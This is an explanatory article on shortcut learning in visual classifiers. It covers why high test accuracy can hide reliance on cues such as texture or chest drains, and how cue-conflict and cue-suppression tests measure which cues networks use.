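# Shortcut learning in visual classifiers: why high test accuracy can rest on low-level cues

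## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system reaches the right answers by a rule that its makers did not intend and that stops working when circumstances change. The usual example is a classifier that labels cows correctly when they stand on grass but fails when one stands on a beach, because it was relying on the grass. Researchers knew of such failures long before they had a common name for them, and described them as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered these cases under the present term. It took most of its examples from vision, where readers can see the misleading cue in the image.

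### Training a classifier and grading it

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A mid-sized network of the kind hospitals have tried on X-rays has about seven million weights.

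A training program sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, or with weights from an earlier task, and runs the network on a batch of images that people have labelled. For each image it computes a loss, most often −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is near zero when p is near one, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches for many thousands of steps. The calculation uses only the pixels and the labels, and the label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels show the cow.

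A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so developers test it on different ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe the normal practice of splitting one collection into a part for training, a part for tuning choices such as when to stop, and a part that stays untouched until the end. Because the split is random, the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The share the classifier gets right is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share it would get right on further images from the same source, and a network that has merely memorised its training images will do badly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the test to a contract that guarantees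 only average performance on future data from the training distribution.

### The terms

A *cue* is any property of an image that carries information about its label, such as outline, texture, colour or background. The *intended feature* is the cue the makers want the classifier to use, usually because it will still predict the label when conditions change. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when its cue and the intended feature predict different labels. The ordinary held-out test measures *matched accuracy*, which is accuracy on images whose cues and labels go together as they did in training. Training images are *majority examples* if the shortcut cue agrees with the label and *minority examples* if it disagrees.

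A conflict image is a test image that contains cues for two different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A suppression image is a test image with one cue weakened or removed, so that the fall in accuracy indicates how much the classifier depended on that cue.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, and they identify them by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training images. Of those that do, some fail on new images from the same distribution, which is overfitting. The rules that pass both checks include the intended one and every shortcut. A shortcut therefore differs from overfitting, and a held-out test, the standard way to detect overfitting, cannot detect it.

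In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

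### Why a high score leaves the rule open

The argument that matched accuracy cannot identify the rule has three premises:

1. If two rules give the same answer on all but a small share of matched images, their matched accuracies differ by at most that share.
2. Training lowers the loss on the training images, and the held-out test counts correct answers on more images of the same kind. Neither procedure takes in any other information about what the rule depends on.
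3. When a cue nearly always accompanies the label, a rule based on that cue and a rule based on the intended feature can agree on nearly all matched images.

A model can therefore reach a low training loss and a high matched accuracy with either rule. The second premise needs a qualification, because gradient training often arrives at one rule much more readily than another. But nothing ensures that the rule it arrives at more readily is the one the developer intended.

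Numbers show how bad this can get. Take ten classes of object, and suppose that each class has a characteristic surface texture which appears on 95% of its images. On the other 5% the texture belongs to some other class. One classifier reads only the texture. Another ignores texture and recognises the object, with 90% success whatever the surface looks like. Test both on 10,000 matched images, of which 9,500 have the right texture and 500 a misleading one:

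| | Correct, texture agrees (9,500) | Correct, texture misleads (500) | Matched accuracy | Accuracy on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture rule | 9,500 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Object recogniser | 8,550 | 450 | 90% | 90% |

A developer who picks the rule with the higher matched score will pick the texture rule. This happens whenever the cue's reliability exceeds the object recogniser's accuracy. If the object recogniser improved to 95%, the two would tie, although the texture rule would still get every conflict image wrong. Even a perfect recogniser would score only five points higher than the texture rule.

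Those 500 images in the matched test set contain the evidence, but the average accuracy hides it. Someone who had recorded the texture of every test image could score the 500 separately and find an accuracy of zero, but they would need to have thought of texture beforehand.

Researchers in this area often make a cue match the label in 95% of training images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, did this with two cues in a dataset of cars: the background and a nearby object. If the cues are independent, both match the label in 90.25% of training images. The most informative images, in which neither cue matches, make up only 0.25%.

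Real networks behave much as the table suggests. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network to separate cats from dogs in small photographs after adding four artificial cues (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Matched accuracy was 99.2%, but accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of misleading cues was 0.0%. The animals alone, without the added cues, supported an accuracy of only about 73%, so a network that relied on the animals would have scored far lower on the ordinary test. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used ten classes of handwritten digit and a texture that always matched the label. They measured 98.7% accuracy on matched images and 0.5% on conflict images, averaged over simple classifiers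 that they fitted to the outputs of ten fixed image representations.

Models that score higher on test images matched to the training data often score higher on shifted images too, a pattern called accuracy on the line, but the pattern can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on digits whose colour was correlated with the label in training, but less so in the shifted test images. Models that did better on matched images also did better on shifted ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

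D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks for practical uses, including medical imaging, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The networks' held-out scores stayed nearly the same, but their performance on specially designed stress tests varied. The held-out scores therefore could not show which networks would do worse on the stress tests.

Ordinary test accuracy occasionally reveals a shortcut, when the test images happen to lack a cue that is common in the training images. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection for training and comparing classifiers, has a class for cardboard cartons. Li and colleagues noticed that many of the training images in this class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton factories, but none of the validation images in the class do. A standard network classified 48% of the validation cartons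 correctly, compared with 76% of validation images across all classes. If the watermark had been as common in the validation images as in the training images, the weakness would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-documented natural case comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain.

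In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 such images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that the cases it missed very often had no drain. He then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The researchers scored the network by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results for this kind of model, but it was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one.

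A patient with a drain has already been treated and is usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network was worst on the patients who needed it most, and its overall score did not show this.

The gap alone does not prove that the network was detecting drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the images with drains also had more accurate labels, which would raise the score on them for a different reason. Still, the pattern has turned up repeatedly. A 2022 benchmark, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested a well-known network of the same family and found that it performed poorly on cases without tubes. The network's results improved as the proportion of cases with tubes went up, so a tester could raise the score by changing the mix of patients.

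The problem persists in newer kinds of model. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays to text instead of on a fixed list of labels. Five of them did better on pneumothorax when drains were present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of one of the six and found a much smaller gap, an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

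That smaller number may be misleading. Pedersen and colleagues also sorted the images *without* pneumothorax by drain, so a rule that detected only drains could not separate images with pneumothorax from those without it in either group. The gap between the groups is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on drains. The sorting was also unreliable, because another network had supplied the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax. The researchers inspected five images by eye and found that three marked "no drain" had one. Splitting a test by a cue requires knowing which images contain it, and in real collections that information is often unreliable.

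Zech and colleagues varied the cue themselves in a study of chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one hospital system and 1.2% of those from the other. Networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately.

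They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was the same at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on matched images and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system not used in training. When the rates were 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other, the AUC rose to 0.899 on matched images and fell to 0.641 at the third hospital system. As in the table of textures and objects, making the hospital a better cue raised the score on matched images while apparently making the classifier worse. The decline is uncertain because the third hospital system had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the uncertainty ranges around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

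### Is a shortcut a mistake at all?

A statistician might object that there is nothing wrong with using a predictive cue. If texture is right 95% of the time and the best available reading of the object is right 90% of the time, following texture is the better choice. Alavi shows this in a simple case with two classes and cues that are independent of each other given the label. With unlimited data, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a cue that is right with probability p has weight log(p/(1−p)). The weight is about 2.9 for a cue at 95% and 2.2 for one at 90%, so the rule follows the 95% cue when the two disagree.

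The objection is correct about the training distribution, and the definition of a shortcut allows for this. The vote of 2.9 is right as long as the cue stays at 95%. If the cue dropped to 50% in a new setting, the right vote would be zero, but a network with fixed weights would still give it 2.9. Calling the rule a shortcut is a claim about how it performs in that new setting. Critics of shortcuts sometimes overlook the accuracy lost by avoiding them. In the ten-class example, insisting on the object recogniser lowers accuracy by five points as long as conditions stay the same.

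The objection also does not apply to a large class of cases. D'Amour and colleagues separate two ways a classifier can come to depend on the wrong thing. In the first, the cue holds information that the rest of the image lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor may have known things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule on such data has to use the ink. In the second, the object alone determines the label with near certainty, as it does in much of everyday vision. A rule based on the object would then score at least as well as one based on the cue. There is no statistical reason to prefer the cue, so if the network relies on it anyway, the explanation has to lie in how training works.

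Another objection concerns the word "intended", since the same cue can be a shortcut for one task and the right evidence for another. In a well-known 2019 experiment, networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, which is an error if the task is to identify the animal but a good answer if the task is to identify the surface. For recognising materials, texture is the right evidence and outline is the likely shortcut. A classifier trained on marble statues and wooden chairs, for example, could do very well by detecting human outlines. Texture tasks have other shortcuts too, some of them in the coarse, low-frequency content of the image. Similarly, the chest drain is a bad sign of an untreated pneumothorax but an excellent sign of a treated one.

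Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Alavi cites a result that two different causal accounts of the world can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ on which cue will remain stable, so the training data alone cannot determine the intended solution. A classifier's makers therefore have to specify it by saying what the task is.

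Calling a rule a shortcut also requires specifying the conditions under which it fails. The 2020 definition requires only that the rule fail under "more challenging" tests, without saying which. Zech and colleagues observe that hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains might pass tests at many new hospitals and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) similarly concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that good results on data from elsewhere do not guarantee that a COVID-19 classifier is using signs of disease, since the same confounding cue may be present there too.

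The notion of a shortcut is still not arbitrary. Once someone has stated the task and the conditions under which the classifier has to work, an experiment can determine whether a given rule fails under those conditions. By this definition, relying on texture or background is not always a fault. Elephant skin is real evidence of an elephant, and a classifier that ignored it would discard useful information. The problem arises when the classifier lets the skin texture override everything else in the picture. Testing for this requires showing the network a picture in which the texture conflicts with the other evidence.

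## Cue-conflict tests: which cue wins when two disagree

A *cue-conflict test* uses conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, to measure a classifier's *preference*, meaning which of two disagreeing cues decides its answer. Preference differs from *reliance*, which is how much accuracy depends on a cue being present at all. A driver might follow the satnav whenever it contradicts the road signs, yet find the way well with it switched off. Likewise, a classifier might prefer texture in every conflict and still lose little accuracy when blurring removes the texture.

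### The 2019 experiment

The best-known cue-conflict test sets texture against shape. It concerned convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The usual account was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but some findings did not fit. CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set out to decide between shape and texture. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and people usually give it that date.)

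They first tried simply removing the texture, by turning photographs into black silhouettes or edge drawings. The networks did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so the low scores might have reflected unfamiliarity with drawings of any kind. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs and still separated the two cues. They made them as follows:

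1. They chose 16 everyday classes, from airplane and bear to oven and truck, and collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per class. They also collected 48 texture images, three per class. For animals these were close-ups of skin or fur. Few man-made objects have a surface of their own, so for those the team mostly used photographs of many copies crowded together, such as a mass of bottles.
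2. They showed all these source images to four CNNs and replaced any image that one of the four got wrong.
3. They merged object photographs with texture images by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image while monitoring the responses inside an already trained network. The responses at each position have to resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. The correlations between responses, averaged over all positions, have to resemble those for the texture image. Averaging discards position, so this second requirement fixes the surface pattern without fixing where anything goes.
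4. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them the two classes were the same, which left 1,200 real conflicts.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said there was "no right or wrong answer". The networks gave probabilities for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which the researchers mapped onto the same 16. An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither, and the researchers compared only the first two:

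| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Deeper, wider and more compressed CNNs also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different photograph collection. The preference was not built into the architecture, because a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images gave 81% shape answers. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape preference when the researchers told them to ignore shape and click on the texture.

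### What the score leaves out

Researchers usually report the result as a single number:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

*Conflict accuracy* is the share of cue-conflict images that the classifier assigns to the class of the intended feature, here shape. The *texture-choice rate* is the share it assigns to the class of the texture. Shape bias is the conflict accuracy divided by the sum of the two rates, so it excludes images that the classifier assigns to neither class.

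Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that two models can have the same shape bias but very different accuracy. A model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model with 80% and 20%. Over 1,200 images, the first model's answer matches the shape 96 times, the texture 24 times and neither 1,080 times. The second model's answer matches one of the two cues every time.

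Random guessing among the 16 classes would produce about 75 shape answers and 75 texture answers, for a shape bias of 50%, which is higher than that of any of the four CNNs. Damage that makes a texture-following network guess more often will therefore raise its shape bias, and the rise will look like a growing preference for shape. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to 2, shape bias rose while ordinary accuracy fell, and the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative (2026)* includes a model with an untrained final classification layer. It still gets a shape-or-texture percentage for every class, and the percentages vary widely.

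The original paper plotted, beside each result, how often the observer had named either cue, but usually only the ratio is quoted. The ratio's defect matters less for the original comparison, because random guessing pulls scores towards 50% from both sides and so cannot explain people's 96% or VGG-16's 17%. Scores near 50% are harder to trust, as is any increase towards 50% reported without the separate rates for each cue.

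### Objections to the images and the procedure

Other criticisms concern how the images were made and how the answers were collected. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised several, and Kim and colleagues added more. Some mean that better images would have changed the measured number, while others don't affect the number but cast doubt on what people concluded from it.

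Many of the texture images contain shapes. Geirhos and colleagues counted a photograph packed with clocks as a texture because its statistics are much the same everywhere, but each clock in it still has a shape. Burgert and colleagues show a boat merged with a chair "texture" that adds recognisable pieces of chair as well as the chairs' colour. Kim and colleagues found that, across classes, accuracy on the transferred textures was correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which should not happen if the textures carried no shape. The networks did give the class of the texture image as often as reported, but this is weaker evidence that they relied on texture, because a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock. The problem is smaller for the five animal classes, where the texture was mostly plain skin or fur.

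The second objection is that the background favors the texture class. The source objects stood on white, but style transfer covers the whole canvas, so an airplane merged with clocks has clock pattern all around it. CNNs add up local evidence from every position, and Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture class therefore gets far more evidence than the shape class. This would inflate the measured texture preference. The original paper includes a partial check. The researchers also filled object silhouettes with textures and left the background white, and the networks' texture preference was weaker on those images. However, filling a silhouette also erases inner contours such as eyes and wheels, so the background was not the only difference. Losing those contours should, if anything, have weakened the shape cue, so the background may matter more than the check suggests.

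Style transfer also gives no control over how much of each cue survives. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a keyboard merged with elephant skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard, and in another, clocks hide a bear. When they asked people to name both classes in the old images, people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from not recognising the texture. CNNs, by contrast, named the shape far less often than the texture.

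The team's initial screening of the source images only partly addresses the problem of unequal cue strength. It showed that the networks could recognise each texture by itself, but not that they could recognise each shape by itself, because the object photographs had both shape and texture. Unequal strength threatens both the number and the conclusion, since a network that appears to prefer texture might have been unable to make out the shape. This distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier, as the answer is wrong either way, but it matters a lot for explaining what training did.

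Another problem is that the test allows only 16 classes. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, the scorer records "cat" because rabbit is not on the list. Kim and colleagues found that CNNs named the shape class of the old images 4% of the time and the texture class 21% of the time when all labels were allowed, compared with 20% and 30% under the restricted list. Their figures for individual networks suggest that shape bias often changes much less. ResNet-50's shape bias rises only from 19% with all labels to 22% with the short list, but that of one network trained to resist adversarial attacks falls from 90% to 74%. The restriction can therefore distort measured shape bias, which mostly affects comparisons between networks.

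The last objection affects only the human result. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that these may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure. The group told to follow texture used the same icons, so its results do not rule this out. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own experiment, but it removed cues instead of setting them against each other. Rerunning the conflict test with written names would be a simple way to settle the matter. People's shape preference was 53 percentage points higher than that of AlexNet, the most shape-preferring of the four networks, and the icons seem unlikely to account for a gap that large.

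Burgert and colleagues also raise a more basic objection: even with perfect images, a cue can win a conflict because it is conspicuous, so winning is weak evidence that the classifier needs that cue in ordinary photographs. When they removed cues one at a time, they found that standard CNNs depended most on local shape. This contradicts the claim that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture, but it is compatible with texture winning when the two conflict.

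### Measuring each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 20 classes drawn from ImageNet, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (hourglass, clock, iPod) and ten mainly by texture (strawberry, brain coral, cheetah). Each class has 300 source pictures. To make a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it crops patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them so that no larger structure survives. People then removed failed images by hand, although the main results were the same without this step.

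An image scores 1 if the correct label comes first in the network's full ranking of labels, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and texture sensitivity works the same way. The benchmark also reports a "shape preference", which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. That ratio has the same defect as the old one, but the benchmark reports both sensitivities alongside it.

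The researchers tested the new images on 66 people and the old ones on 22. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.98 for the new shape images and 0.80 for the new textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the old. This comparison somewhat favours the new images, because raters of the old ones had to name two classes in one blended picture. With all labels allowed, CNNs also did better on the new images, recognising 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% for the old.

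Several comparisons between networks change as a result. Four of the networks give an idea of how much:

| | Shape bias, 2019 images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, blended training images | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

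BagNet-9 processes image regions no more than nine pixels wide separately, then adds up their evidence at the end. It therefore cannot detect an object's outline, and its shape sensitivity is close to zero, which is good evidence that the new shape images measure what they should. The standard ResNet-50 is balanced between shape and texture, although it is the network that made texture bias widely known.

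The results reverse most clearly for adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations chosen to mislead the network. On the old images, it seems to make a network that relied on texture rely on shape instead, but on the new ones the network recognises shapes *less* well than before. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of a fault in the old test, and it does weaken any argument that uses shape bias to show that adversarial training teaches shape recognition.

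The network trained on blended images is harder to interpret. Its training recipe mixed pairs of photographs, among other changes, and its shape sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.85, but its shape bias on the old images stayed at about 20%. The old images may be too poor to show the improvement. Or the network may recognise shapes very well but still let texture override them, which is the case one would most want to catch when looking for shortcuts. REFINED-BIAS cannot distinguish the two explanations because it never puts both cues in the same picture. Despite its name for the ratio, it measures how well a network can recognise each cue. Measuring preference, in the sense used here, still requires images in which the cues conflict.

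The benchmark's results also call for caution because shape and texture sensitivity are measured on different objects. Comparing the two therefore partly means comparing objects, such as hourglasses with strawberries. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark largely by checking that its results matched the effects they expected from various training methods, and two of the five groups of methods contained only three networks each. When they used less distinctive classes, the expected shifts towards shape were no longer statistically significant.

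Still, the new test clears up at least one confusion. On the old images, higher ImageNet accuracy correlates with texture preference when only the training method varies, but with shape preference when the architecture varies, and researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from these two patterns. On the new images, higher accuracy correlates with shape preference in both comparisons. The ranking of architectures also changes. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Swin and CMT, two later designs that put more emphasis on local detail, have higher shape sensitivity than the plain version, a difference that did not show up on the old test.

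### Where current models stand

The texture preference reported in 2018 occurs mainly in CNNs trained on ImageNet labels. Models trained on captioned pictures tend to rely more on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60% for a large version of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. They also tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. On multiple-choice questions, most of these scored between 53% and 74%, well below people. GPT-4V, a commercial model of the time, was an outlier that leaned more towards texture.

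Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the typical shape bias of neural networks of every kind at 20% to 40%. That range is too low for the caption-trained models, but it fits standard CNNs. The networks they trained on images that imitate the gradual sharpening of a child's eyesight reached 90% to 94%.

Lu and colleagues say that a score like that need not mean a network recognises whole shapes. They ran a second test on scenes whose elements together form a recognisable figure, such as a landscape laid out so that it looks like an animal. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which has a high shape bias, found 14% of the hidden figures, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues' best network found 36%. Three models that have since been replaced by newer ones did worse than that,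 even when prompted to look for the shape: GPT-4o found 15%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21% and Llama 4 Scout 12%.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) removes texture as a competing cue. It uses an image generator to produce sets of 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures contain the same local patterns, and a network gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. Chance is below 2%, and a network cannot improve its score merely by becoming worse at using texture.

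The best of the 86 models, which came close to human performance, were transformers trained either with captions (SigLIP and EVA-CLIP) or without any labels (DINOv2). ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of anagram scores. Two transformers of the same size scored 76% and 75% on ImageNet, but the one trained on labels solved 24% of the anagram pairs and the one trained on captions solved 78%. Shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. Adversarial training steadily raised shape bias but did not change the anagram score, which supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion about those networks.

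Other recent studies also found that newer models can use shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that, for most of the models tested, simple classifiers fitted to a transformer's outputs could still separate objects from background after random textures replaced the original ones. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in every version they tested of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On the 2019 images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had shown such a preference. These results do not establish that these models always follow shape when it conflicts with texture.

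Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested the newest vision-language models on a wider set of conflicts in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They used open models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, along with two later Qwen models. The seven conflicts included left against right, foreground against background, and an object against a written word, but not shape against texture. Every class appeared equally often in every role, and more than 54,000 people answered the same questions online.

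The models differed in which cues they relied on. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object over the written word 29% of the time and the largest did so 97% of the time, compared with 68% for people. The test closest to shape versus texture combined the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse picture in 80% of cases, and no model did so in more than 61%. This gap resembles the older one between people and models on shape and texture, because coarse detail carries much of an object's overall form. The resemblance is loose, since edges are also fine detail.

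Which cue these models follow also depends on the prompt. Gemma-4-12B followed the written word 7% of the time when asked which option best describes the image, and 99% of the time when the prompt directed it to the text. Prompting worked about as well for choosing between left and right, but much less well for choosing between coarse and fine detail. In the 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%.

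One of the seven conflicts shows that unequal cue strength is still a problem in current tests. A mathematical transform can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Gavrikov and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. People chose the phase picture 97% of the time and every model did so at least 98.7% of the time, the strongest apparent preference in the study. But the four models tested with prompts directing them to the amplitude picture could barely recognise it. They named it only 2% of the time, and the share of answers that fitted neither picture rose from 4% to 29%.

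## Cue-suppression tests: what happens when a cue is taken away

A *cue-suppression test* measures how much a classifier relies on a cue by weakening or removing that cue and recording how much accuracy falls. Researchers usually report retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that classifies 90% of the original photographs correctly and 72% of the smoothed ones retains 80% of its accuracy.

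### Preferring texture without depending on it

Suppose a classifier scores each class by adding three points if the texture matches and two if the shape matches. On a typical photograph of a cat, "cat" gets five points and the highest-scoring wrong class gets one by chance. If the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two, so texture wins every such conflict. But if someone smooths away the fur without adding another texture, "cat" still wins by two points to one.

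The conflict result depends on whether texture outweighs shape, but in the suppression test shape only has to outweigh the accidental points, which is much easier. If the accidental score sometimes reached three, the classifier would misclassify some smoothed cats.

Two studies of similar networks suggest that a classifier can favor texture when cues conflict and still keep most of its accuracy when texture is suppressed. Kim and colleagues tested eight ResNet-50s on the 2019 conflict images. The networks had been trained with modern recipes, which mix or mask the training photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 78% to 81% matched the texture. Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in ordinary photographs and found that a ResNet-50 trained with the same kind of recipe retained 87% of its accuracy.

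### Six ways to damage a photograph

Burgert and colleagues used two transformations for each of three cues. To check them, they altered 800 ImageNet photographs and measured how much texture and shape remained, on a scale where 1 means as much as in the original:

| Transformation | What it does | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle | Cuts the image into squares and reorders them at random | 1.00 | 0.18 |
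| Patch rotation | Rotates each square without moving it | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | Smooths everything | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Greyscale | Removes colour | not reported | not reported |
| Channel shuffle | Swaps the red, green and blue values | not reported | not reported |

The figures in the first two rows are for a six-by-six grid. The texture score averages the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape score averages two comparisons of the edges in the altered image with those in the original. The team tried and rejected three other smoothing filters, two because they destroyed too much shape and one because it left too much texture.

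The formula caps the texture score at 1, so the score can't reflect any fine detail that shuffling adds along the borders of the squares. The shape score compares edges position by position, so it counts an edge as lost even if it has only moved. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape score, though the object is as recognisable as before. The 0.18 for patch shuffle therefore somewhat overstates the damage, because edges inside the squares survive.

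### What people and networks retained

For the main experiment, the researchers took 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday classes, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw each photograph in one of five versions: intact, shuffled in a three-by-three grid, shuffled in a six-by-six grid, smoothed with the bilateral filter, or in greyscale. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so seeing an intact copy could not help anyone recognise an altered one. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise for the same length of time. Participants then clicked on one of 16 written class names or on a button marked "not clear".

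The networks classified the same images. For each of the 16 classes, the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes that belonged to it, and they counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. The retained accuracies were:

| | 3×3 shuffle ("global shape") | 6×6 shuffle ("local shape") | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
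| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer, trained on captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

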